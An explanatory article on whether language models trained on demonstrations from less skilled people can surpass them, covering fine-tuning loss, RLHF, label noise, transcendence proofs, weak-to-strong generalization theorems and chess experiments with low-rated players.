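# Training AI models on demonstrations from people less skilled than the model

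## How models learn from demonstrations, and what it means for the demonstrator to be worse

Developers usually teach an AI language model how to behave by giving it examples to imitate, called demonstrations. The demonstrator, a person or sometimes another model, writes the kind of answer the developers want, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. This method developed when people wrote better answers than models did. In some domains, models now write better answers than people, which raises the question of whether imitation limits a model to the level of its demonstrators. The claim that it does is called the imitation ceiling.

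If the ceiling is real, a system that learns by copying people can only become as good as the best available experts, and improving it further requires another kind of training. If it is not, ordinary human examples may stay useful well after the model has surpassed the people who write them.

### From predicting text to imitating answers

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of writing. It gains a great deal of knowledge this way, but no particular habit of answering questions. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in its training text.

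Supervised fine-tuning changes the habit. Developers collect pairs of a prompt and a demonstrated response, then adjust the model's parameters so that it gives the demonstrated responses a higher probability. As *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes, this is often the first stage of a longer process. The quantity that training drives down is the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated response $y$ of $T$ tokens, it is

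$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta(y_t \mid \dots)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the demonstrator's next token given the prompt and the demonstrator's earlier tokens. Training sums this loss over all the demonstrations.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the demonstration is the single token "Canberra". If the model gives that token a probability of 0.5, the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 0.69. Raising the probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to about 0.11. Suppose instead that ten people answer the question, and seven write "Canberra" while three write "Sydney". The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3. A model that already gave Canberra 0.9 and Sydney 0.1 would have a higher loss, 0.76, so training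 would lower its probability for Canberra towards 0.7 to match the less reliable demonstrators. But if its developers set it to always give its most probable answer, it would still answer "Canberra" every time, even though three of the ten demonstrators wrote "Sydney".

The loss measures how closely a model matches the demonstrations. It tracks correctness only to the extent that the demonstrations are correct, and even then only loosely. *Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) points out that two models can fit the same demonstrations equally well and still differ in how often they are wrong. Suppose a mathematics problem has several valid solutions, the training set contains one of them, and two models each give that solution a probability of 0.6. Their losses are identical even if one model spreads the remaining 0.4 over other valid solutions and the other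 spreads it over mistakes. *RASFT* (2026) also starts from the observation that an expert's worked solution is only one possible way to reach the answer.

The fine-tuning loss has no term for who the demonstrator was. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) emphasize that the same loss applies to answers from people, stronger models, a search procedure, or the model itself after a program has removed the wrong ones. So the limits of fine-tuning depend on what the demonstrations contain. Li and Liu also distinguish elicitation, which makes a model more reliable at something it could already do, from creation, which gives it an ability it could not practically reach before. They count much of instruction-following, formatting and style as elicitation. The distinction affects the ceiling on what a model can learn from a less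 skilled demonstrator, because someone who only has to elicit an ability may not need to have much of it.

### Writing, comparing and specifying

Writing answers is one of three jobs people do in training. They also label or compare existing answers and specify the criteria a good answer must meet.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model of that name, reports that the company stopped collecting written demonstrations at 27,540. Its staff had checked 180 examples by hand and were surprised to find that the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with the ones people had written. The company focused on comparisons instead and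 collected about 1.4 million.

Meta's researchers reasoned that a model fine-tuned on written answers is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators", whereas people can compare two answers that are both better than anything they could write. They observe that people can appreciate and criticise art without being accomplished artists. This is an argument from analogy, and some of Meta's own figures suggest where it may fail. The reward model for helpfulness predicted annotators' choices about 81% of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly more helpful than the other. Its accuracy fell to 55%, little better than chance, when they had marked the difference as negligible or were unsure. Annotators also agreed with one another less on close pairs. If two answers differ only in ways the annotator cannot see, comparing them will provide little information.

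Specifying criteria can mean writing a unit test for code or a rubric, which is a list of points for a grader to check. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversation, uses rubrics from 262 physicians with 48,562 separate criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of online consultations in China, uses a real physician's reply to each case only as a starting point for a rubric, not as the model answer. Physicians then corrected the rubric in rounds until they had no more objections, removing criteria that were too specific to the original reply. The benchmark's builders evidently trusted physicians' considered view of what a good reply needs more than any one reply.

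OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes all three jobs. Physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, a separate panel of physicians compared these with a model's answers, and physicians also wrote the rubrics for OpenAI's health evaluations. On one such evaluation, physicians' own answers scored 43.7 and the clinicians' version of ChatGPT scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. So members of a profession can describe a better answer than they usually write, even with ample time. Skill at one job is poor evidence of equal skill at another, and the order of difficulty may vary, since an excellent diagnostician may be very bad at putting the reasons into rules.

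### Less skilled at what?

When answers can be checked, a demonstrator is less skilled than a model in a domain if the demonstrator scores lower on the same tasks under the same conditions. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a study from the early 2000s, seven people marked the simple noun phrases in 100 sentences, and their scores against an existing answer key ranged from 83.86 to 92.92 out of 100. A program that scored 90 on those sentences would be more skilled than three of the seven and less skilled than the other four. The study also treats each person's score as an upper bound on any system trained on that person's work, which is an early form of the imitation ceiling. The trained systems did come close to their own annotators' scores, but that doesn't show they couldn't surpass them.

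A demonstrator who is worse than the model overall may still have something to teach it, because an average score doesn't show which cases each gets right. Suppose a radiologist reads 85 of 100 scans correctly and a model reads 90 correctly. The radiologist is less skilled by the definition, but might still be right about all ten scans that the model gets wrong.

The definition is harder to apply when a demonstration or comparison expresses a preference or a value. It is unclear, for example, what it would mean for someone to be less skilled than a model at saying which of two poems they like. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the answer depends on which of three roles annotators have. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case skill means predicting what the designers would have said. They may provide evidence,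 where expertise matters for questions of fact, but a representative group needs no special qualification to show what a community finds offensive. Or they may have the authority to settle the matter because of whom they represent, as a legislature does. In this last role, there is no independent right answer for them to miss, so it makes little sense to call them less skilled than the model.

Many real tasks involve both shared standards and personal taste. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) found that when different people refined rubrics for the same writing and data-visualisation tasks, 68% to 71% of their criteria reflected standards common to the group, such as backing each claim with numbers. The rest were personal, such as a liking for numbered points. A model could meet the common standards better than a given person does, but it could hardly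 be better at having that person's tastes.

### Three measures

Three statistics recur in the evidence. In a hypothetical example, a reader examines scans from 100 patients, and a reference standard, the best available determination of the true answer, identifies which patients have a disease.

| | Disease (reference) | No disease (reference) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader reports disease | 16 | 8 | 24 |
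| Reader reports no disease | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases that the reader detects, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the reader clears, here 72 of 80, or 90%.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The reader and the reference agree on 88 of the 100 patients, so observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.88. If both gave their verdicts at random in the same proportions, they would both say "disease" with probability 0.24 × 0.20 and both say "no disease" with probability 0.76 × 0.80, so expected agreement $p_e$ is 0.656. Kappa is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, or about 0.65. A reader who said "no disease" for every patient would agree with the reference 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

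Sensitivity and specificity treat one party's verdicts as the truth. Kappa measures agreement and treats both parties alike, so a high kappa does not show that either is right. Researchers often compute it between two experts when nobody knows the truth. Coyne points out that agreement is a sensible check when annotators are tracking a fact or the designers' wishes, but not when they represent a divided population.

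### What a model can learn and what a test can show

Weak human supervision raises two separate worries. One is that training on people's demonstrations or labels keeps the model from becoming better than those people. Verma says flatly that it does, and that a model that imitates can at best match its demonstrator. Verma's leading example is a search agent fine-tuned on thousands of expert traces in which a person found thin results and searched again. On a real question, the agent searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. But that agent fell short of its demonstrators, so it is weak evidence about whether another agent could surpass them.

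The other worry is that if people less accurate than the model wrote the answer key, the test may not show that the model is better. Suppose that four of the reader's eight apparent false alarms in the table were real cases that the reference missed. The reader's true specificity is then 72 of 76, about 95%, and true sensitivity is 20 of 24, about 83%. The table shows only 90% and 80% because it counts those four correct answers as errors.

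In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) distinguish a model's accuracy against the truth, which may be unobservable, from its agreement with human labels, and criticize many benchmarks for conflating the two. Games avoid this problem because wins and losses show whether a program that learned from mediocre players has surpassed them, whereas labeling the sentiment of a sentence produces no comparable result to check.

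*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) describes a small simulation in which two annotators labelled each item "yes" or "no" at random, both with the same probability of "yes" for that item. They agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.16. A simple statistical model trained on 1,000 of their labels agreed with them at about 0.35, because it learned which label was more likely for each item and always gave that one. The model had the right form and enough data to be close to the best possible, so its score was low mostly because the labels used to test it were noisy. In further simulations, the model's advantage could disappear when it lacked information that the annotators were using. The result therefore shows that agreement between annotators is not a general ceiling on model performance, but it does not guarantee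 that a model will exceed that agreement.

Human labels are sometimes too unreliable to test a judge against. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people labelled what had become of research questions in astronomy, and agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.17. The paper concludes that this figure "caps everything", because no judge, human or model, can be shown to be reliable using such labels. Two leading AI models agreed with each other at 0.60 on the same items, but that does not show whether they were more accurate than the people or shared mistakes with each other.

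Medicine is a good source of evidence on both limits, partly because its experts have recorded their disagreements. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read independently. The five agreed unanimously on whether the heart was enlarged in 162 of the X-rays and split three to two in 142. Three other radiologists matched the majority 98% of the time on the unanimous scans and 66% on the split ones. Medicine also has formal methods for such cases, including expert panels and adjudication, in which experts who disagree re-examine the case until they reach a decision. Elangovan and colleagues also examined a large set of mammograms in which two doctors read each image and a further consensus reading settled disagreements. They warn against treating an adjudicator's verdict as certain, since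 a different adjudicator might have decided the other way.

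## What theory says about learning from worse teachers

### The case for a ceiling

Verma holds that imitation can at best match the demonstrator, and argues that more demonstrations would not help because listing cases cannot teach judgement. Whether a search agent should search again depends on the question, the results so far and what the model has already learned, so the demonstrations would have to cover every situation the agent will ever meet.

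DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, designed a training method around the same belief. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a model trained to reason, describes performance as "inherently capped" by human examples. Its researchers suspected that imitating human reasoning would keep a model from finding better methods that no person uses, so they skipped supervised fine-tuning and began with reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and a program rewarded correct final answers in the required format without judging the reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

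This result shows how far a model can get without human examples of reasoning, but not how far imitation would have taken the same model. The first version's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek returned to demonstrations for its final model, beginning training with thousands of examples written in a conversational style.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading AI researchers, argued more broadly that imitating humans, in isolation, "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence", according to the blog post *deepmind built an ai that invents*. They also believe that AI is close to the limit of what it can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science, as Crouse reported in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (2025). These are forecasts about the field, and the first covers only imitation used in isolation. In one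 setting, however, the ceiling on imitation has been proved mathematically.

### An exact imitator is average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, imagined $k$ experts who answer questions. Expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. For every training question, chance picks one of the experts to answer, and each is equally likely. The training data therefore follow the average of the experts:

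$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

This setting assumes an ideal learner that has unlimited data, can represent any function, and is trained to the lowest possible cross-entropy loss. The loss is the sum of the randomness of the experts' answers, which the learner cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the experts' average, $\bar f$. The divergence is zero only when the two are identical, so the trained model $\hat f$ equals $\bar f$.

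Now give each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $R(f)$ be the average reward of answers drawn from $f$ on some set of test questions. To calculate it, one multiplies each answer's reward by its probability and adds up the results. Averaging the experts' probabilities therefore averages their rewards:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

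An average cannot exceed its largest member, so at least one expert is as good as the model. That completes the proof.

Under this result, the imitator gets the average of its demonstrators' scores. This is a stricter limit than the usual one, which allows a model to match its best demonstrator. If three experts score 50%, 60% and 85%, the imitator scores 65%. It matches the best expert only if all the experts are equally good.

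The proof depends on two conditions that developers can change. The model must sample its answers from the probabilities it has learned, and each expert must be equally likely to answer any given question. The proof also assumes a learner that has no biases of its own, fits the data exactly, and has seen every kind of question in the test. Real models differ in all these respects.

### Voting by low-temperature sampling

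Developers can set how strongly a model favours its most probable output. The setting is the temperature, $\tau$. In its usual form it turns a probability $p_y$ into

$$\frac{p_y^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{z} p_z^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5 the first answer's probability rises to 0.69, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.98. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives its most probable answer every time. Zhang and colleagues used a slightly different formula with the same limit.

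The model's probabilities are an average of the experts', so its most probable answer is the one with the most support among them. Sampling at low temperature is in effect a vote. Zhang and colleagues used the term "transcendence" for a model outscoring every expert who produced its data. They proved that, in their setting, sufficiently low temperatures achieve this if and only if the answers that win the vote are better, on average, than the best expert's answers.

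At very low temperature, a model trained on several experts' answers almost always gives the most common answer, even if that answer makes up less than half of the total. Suppose a question has three possible answers and the second is correct. One expert gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, while another gives the third answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. Both experts are usually wrong, but their average gives the second answer 40% and each of the others 30%, so the model is almost always right.

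A model can outperform even a single expert if the expert's errors are random. Zhang and colleagues considered an expert who gives the right answer most of the time and otherwise guesses. They also considered a group of specialists, each perfect in one area and guessing everywhere else. With ten such specialists and four possible answers to each question, one specialist knows the answer and nine guess. Averaged across the specialists, the right answer has a probability of 0.325 and each wrong answer 0.225. If the ten areas are equally common in the test, each specialist scores 32.5% alone, while the model scores 100% at low temperature because it picks the most probable answer.

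These are extreme cases, because a person who gets a question wrong would usually get it wrong again. It is more realistic to suppose that each expert has a settled answer to each question. Take experts who are each right on 60% of yes/no questions, and suppose that a model learns how many of them favour each answer and gives the more popular one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five experts are right is

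$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.683$$

With 101 experts the figure is about 98%. The principle goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785.

Now suppose all the experts are wrong on the same 25% of questions, perhaps because they learned from the same outdated textbook. To be right on 60% overall, each must be right on 80% of the rest. If their errors on the rest are independent, the results are as follows.

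| Number of experts voting | All errors independent | All wrong on the same 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 75.0% |
| 101 | about 98% | 75.0% |

With five experts, the group with shared errors scores slightly higher because its members are more reliable on the questions where voting helps. But its score cannot exceed 75%, however many experts join. A small trial could therefore mislead researchers about how much a larger group of demonstrators would add.

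Lowering the temperature can also do harm. If 70% of demonstrators share a misconception and the rest answer correctly, a model that samples answers in proportion to the demonstrations will be right 30% of the time, but at very low temperature it will almost never be right.

Long answers add a complication, because a model usually applies the temperature to one token at a time. Suppose that 40% of demonstrated solutions begin one way and lead to answer A. The other 60% lead to answer B, but half of these begin a second way and half a third. A model that always chooses the most probable opening will arrive at A, although most demonstrators chose B. One remedy is to sample several complete solutions and take the most common final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that doing this with repeated attempts by a single reasoning model raised its AIME accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7%.

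A model sampled at low temperature is no longer imitating anyone, so the proposition about exact imitation still holds. But the training is the same whatever the temperature, so the proposition does not imply that training on demonstrations leaves a model no better than its demonstrators. Whether voting works outside mathematics depends on how people's errors are distributed. In an early test in chess, it worked for some groups of players but not for others.

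Zhang and colleagues stress that voting removes errors but is no evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not. An answer can win the vote only if at least one demonstrator sometimes gives it. For example, a doctor who never made careless mistakes would be better than any real doctor, but would not have discovered any new medicine.

### Experts who write about what they know

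*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform all its sources. Skill denoising is the voting just described, in which independent errors cancel. In skill selection, different experts supply the answers in different areas. Skill generalization combines the knowledge of several experts to answer questions that none of them could.

People who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, so a vote among them may give the wrong answer. Selection matters because a model can still do well if most of its training data on a subject comes from people who understand it. Lawyers, for example, write more about law than other people do, which violates the condition that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

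For two experts, $a$ and $b$, let $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$ be the rewards they can expect on question $x$, and let $g_a(x)$ and $g_b(x)$ be the shares of the training answers to that question that come from each. Abreu and colleagues proved that the model can surpass both experts only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

In words, each expert must tend to contribute more on the questions where that expert is better. The reason becomes clear if one writes out the score of an exact imitator:

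$$R(\hat f) = \frac{R(f_a)+R(f_b)}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]$$

The first term is the average from the ceiling proof, and the second is the gain from selection. A positive gain is necessary to beat the better expert but may not be enough, because the expectation has to exceed the difference between the two experts' overall scores.

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of medical and legal questions. A doctor and a lawyer each get 90% right in their own field and 50% in the other, so both score 70% overall. If each writes 90% of the training answers in their own field, a model trained on those answers gets 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%, or 86%, right in both fields. If they contribute equally to both fields, it gets 70%. If each writes only 10% of the answers in their own field, it gets 54%. The model can therefore outscore both teachers without voting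 or a sampling temperature below 1.

How developers collect demonstrations may therefore matter as much as whom they ask. Unlike people who write on the web, annotators working through a randomly assigned queue don't choose their subjects. Random assignment recreates the condition under which Zhang and colleagues proved the ceiling. Sending each case to a suitable specialist, or letting annotators skip cases they are unsure about, should restore some of the advantage, though not where people are confident but wrong.

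### Combining facts that no demonstrator holds

Denoising and selection require some demonstrator to give the right answer at least occasionally. Generalization, which Abreu and colleagues define by test questions that never appear in the training data, doesn't require this.

Suppose one person writes that a violinist was born in the town of Ostel, and another writes that Ostel is in the province of Karsia. Neither person can say which province the violinist comes from, but a model trained on both statements could combine them to answer this two-step question.

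The training loss doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to combine facts, because the loss depends only on the questions in the training data. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model may learn to do this if it tends towards simple solutions, and if storing single facts and a rule for joining them is simpler than memorizing every two-step answer. They tested this in a simulated world of fictional people and places.

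This is the only one of the three in which the model gives a correct answer that no demonstrator could have given. It also matters less here who the best demonstrator is, because someone with a low average score might supply the one fact that everyone else lacks. What the model does with that fact depends on its own tendencies, which the ceiling proof leaves out.

### What the learner brings

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies weak-to-strong training, in which a more capable model (the student) learns from the labels of a less capable one (the teacher). It shows mathematically how the student's knowledge from pretraining can filter out the teacher's mistakes.

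The task is to predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. Pretraining has given the student a representation, an internal description of each input as a list of numbers, and fine-tuning learns only how to combine those numbers into a prediction. Let $d(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Write $w$ for the teacher, $s$ for the student trained on its labels and $f^*$ for the truth. The theorem is

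$$d(s,f^*) \le d(w,f^*) - d(s,w)$$

The last term is the misfit, which is how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least that amount.

For example, suppose two molecules both have a true value of 10, but the student's representation makes them look identical, so it must predict the same value for both. The teacher labels them 9 and 13. The student comes closest to those labels by predicting 11 for both. The teacher's average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, the student's is 1, and the misfit between them is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The student improves on the teacher by exactly the misfit because it could not copy the part of the teacher's error that differed between the two molecules.

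In the general proof, each possible set of predictions is a point in space, and $d$ is the squared distance between points. The student can reach a certain region of this space, which contains the truth but may not contain the teacher. Training moves the student to the point in that region nearest the teacher. The lines from that point to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the teacher, so the point would not be the nearest. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances, as the theorem states.

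The step towards the truth has to stay inside the region, so the theorem assumes that the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The region is convex when fine-tuning adjusts only a model's final linear layer, but not necessarily when it adjusts the whole network. The theorem also assumes squared error, enough data to find the nearest point exactly, and a truth that the student can represent perfectly. Charikar and colleagues proved a second version without the last two assumptions, but it has extra error terms. If the student's best possible error is $\varepsilon$, one of these terms grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is much larger than $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

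The extra terms were noticeable in practice. In one experiment, a student network pretrained on molecules learned separately from each of eight much smaller networks to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. With the largest teacher, subtracting the misfit from the teacher's error predicted a student error of 0.90, but the true error was 1.07. The student's error exceeded this simple prediction with all eight teachers, by 0.04 to 0.17. The prediction was still useful for choosing among the eight resulting students, since the one with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest true error.

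Misfit, the student's disagreement with its teacher, does not by itself show that the student has improved. When Charikar and colleagues made the better model the teacher, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy. In another test, they pretrained both networks on very little data. The smaller network learned the better representation, and the larger one lost accuracy by learning from it. A model counts as strong here if its representation is good, whatever its size. A model's disagreement with its human teachers is therefore not evidence that the model is right.

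Language models predict probabilities for words, so a theorem about squared error does not cover them directly. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended it to cross-entropy in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, but they had to reverse the usual training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning heavily penalizes a student for giving little probability to any answer the teacher gives often. The reversed objective penalizes a student for favouring answers the teacher rarely gives, which leaves it freer to ignore some of what the teacher does. They also needed a convex set of models, or an average of many models to approximate one, and 100 were enough in their experiments. Their result therefore gives no guarantee for the fine-tuning developers usually do.

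### When the student copies the mistakes

In the example of the two molecules, the student was left with an error of 1 because the teacher's labels were too high by 1 on average and nothing in the student's representation ruled that out. If the teacher had labelled both molecules 13, the student would have copied the label exactly, and both the misfit and the gain would have been zero. A student avoids only those errors that it cannot easily reproduce. Systematic errors are often easy to reproduce because they follow a pattern. For example, if a radiologist always overlooks fractures in one part of the image, a capable model can learn that habit as readily as it learns to recognize fractures.

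This leads to a difficulty that Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, expressed as a pair of bounds. For classification with the ordinary training objective, they proved that

$$\big|\,d(f^*,s) - d(f^*,w)\,\big| \le C\sqrt{d(w,s)}$$

Here $d$ is the KL divergence and $C$ is a constant. The student's error can differ from the teacher's only to the extent that the two disagree. Training on the teacher's labels reduces that disagreement, so the more closely the student fits them, the less it can improve on the teacher. A student that disagrees with its teacher may also be worse. Yao and colleagues proved a similar bound for how well the student's confidence matches its accuracy, so a student that closely imitates an overconfident teacher becomes overconfident too. They recommend using the best available teacher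 and not training the student on the teacher's labels for too long.

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) describes a case in which a student outperforms its teacher despite being able to reproduce all the teacher's errors. The student is a linear model with far more adjustable parameters than training examples, and it fits every one of the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. As the problem grows, the teacher's accuracy approaches that of random guessing. The student's accuracy approaches 100% if it trains on enough of the teacher's labels, but with too few it also ends up no better than random guessing.

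The explanation has two parts. First, many rules fit a limited set of labels, and training finds the one with the smallest coefficients. This favours the features that pretraining has made prominent, and Wu and Sahai assume that these include the feature that decides the true answer. Second, the teacher's weak but real signal accumulates along that feature, while its errors are spread thinly over very many others. For comparison, if 10,001 independent labels each have a 51% chance of being right, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time.

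Wu and Sahai's result is a reason not to judge a teacher by accuracy alone, but it depends on strong assumptions. They assume normally distributed data and a particular relation between the teacher's features and the student's, and the sharp split between success and guessing appears only in the limit of very large problems. They also note that in earlier experiments with real language models, students sometimes learned to mimic their weak teachers.

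Another limit concerns subjects that the teacher has not mastered. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) studied a student that learns to score responses and knows from pretraining roughly, but not exactly, which feature matters. If each input has 10,000 dimensions and pretraining has narrowed the search to 100 of them, the number of training steps grows with $100^{3/2}$, or 1,000, apart from logarithmic factors, and not with any power of 10,000. The weak teacher only has to help the student find the feature within those 100 dimensions.

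Awano and Suzuki's theorem applies only if the teacher specializes in the task and has already found the relevant feature with little error. Even then, the student's guaranteed accuracy in locating the feature is no better than the teacher's, up to constants and logarithmic factors. They proved that a student can learn a task efficiently from a competent specialist without losing its other abilities, but not that it will surpass the specialist at that task.

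### Bringing out an ability or creating one

The theorems about students and teachers all assume that the student already has most of what it needs. This fits Li and Liu's distinction between eliciting an ability and creating one. They make the distinction more precise by defining a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce with limited sampling, search and training. The limit matters because a language model gives almost every sequence of words at least a tiny probability, so hardly anything is strictly impossible for it.

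One account describes four situations. The model may already produce a behaviour reliably, in which case demonstrations only stabilize it. It may rarely produce the behaviour on a first attempt but do so when it tries many times. The behaviour may lie behind a series of unlikely steps, so the model needs search, planning or tools to reach it. Or it may be out of reach altogether. Training elicits an existing ability in the first two situations, but has to extend what the model can do to succeed in the other two.

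The same analysis applies to reinforcement learning, which critics of imitation often recommend as the way past the ceiling. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best achievable model satisfies

$$\log\frac{q(y_a)}{q(y_b)} = \log\frac{p_0(y_a)}{p_0(y_b)} + \frac{R(y_a)-R(y_b)}{\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of a response before training, $q$ its probability afterwards and $R$ its reward. Suppose a wrong response starts with a probability of 0.5 and earns 0, a right one starts at 0.001 and earns 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After ideal training the right response is about 44 times as likely as the wrong one. If it had started at one in a million, it would still be about 23 times less likely. The reward is the same in both cases, and the starting point decides the outcome.

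Verma's measurements suggest that this limit is real. In experiments that used only a few processors, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on the first attempt by about two percentage points, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. The model had become better at choosing among solutions it could already find, and slightly worse at finding others. Verma concludes that with reward, the demonstrator's skill no longer limits the model, but the original model's limits are harder to overcome.

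Li and Liu point out that when a model learns by imitation, the training loss gives it no signal to discover a behaviour if the demonstrations contain no positive evidence of it. A search procedure or a stronger model can demonstrate behaviours that are new to the student. A weaker person usually can't, though the student can sometimes produce new behaviours by combining pieces of several people's demonstrations. But if a model already has medical knowledge that a junior doctor lacks, training on the doctor's plain but mostly correct notes could lead the model to use that knowledge.

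Before collecting demonstrations, developers can partly check whether the model already has an ability that a less skilled teacher could bring out. They can sample the pretrained model many times on the same problems and count how often a correct answer appears. A behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand will appear at least once in 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time. Correct answers, even rare ones, suggest that the ability is there. However, the check depends on being able to recognize a correct answer, and a single lucky guess can look like an ability.

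## Experiments with simulated and low-rated demonstrators

Chess allows a direct test of the voting argument because a model and the people it learned from can be rated on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on games drawn from a collection of about a billion from Lichess, a free online chess server, covering January to October 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated 1000 or below, a second with a limit of 1300, and a third with a limit of 1500, roughly an average player's rating. On rating scales like this one, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

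The models, called ChessFormers, had 50 million parameters each and learned to predict the next character in a game's written record, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". They received no picture of the board, no rules and no player ratings. They could therefore write illegal moves, and a model lost the game if it produced no legal move in five attempts.

To rate a model, Zhang and colleagues had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three difficulty levels, the easiest rated about 1550 on Lichess. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. The model with a limit of 1500 played about as well as its players. The other two surpassed their players only at low temperatures, as the ceiling proof suggests.

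A gain of nearly 500 points is large, since a person rated 1000 would expect to score only about 5% of the points against someone rated 1500. However, the models never played people, so their ratings depend on how accurately the team had placed Stockfish on the human scale. In a blog post about the work, Zhang and colleagues credit the idea to an earlier program, Maia 1, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and consistently played at around 1500.

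### Fewer blunders

A weak player often plays reasonably until one serious mistake loses the game. If different players blunder in different positions, a vote among them should help most in positions where a blunder is likely. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 games that the model with a limit of 1000 played at low temperature against Stockfish's easiest level. For every move the model made, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at a temperature of 1, then used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each alternative.

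The low-temperature moves raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The estimate changed little in most positions but rose by more than five points in some. In one position, White had pinned a black rook against the queen, and only one rook move avoided heavy losses. As the temperature fell, the model settled on that move.

Voting removed some of the mistakes of players rated 1000, but the model still wasn't a strong player. Its move matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time at low temperature, compared with 23% at a temperature of 1.

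### Why the third model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the games of players rated up to 1500 were not diverse enough. They think a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that players rated 1500 differ from those rated 2000 by more than random mistakes. If average players lose to better ones because they all misjudge the same kinds of position, a vote among them will repeat the misjudgement.

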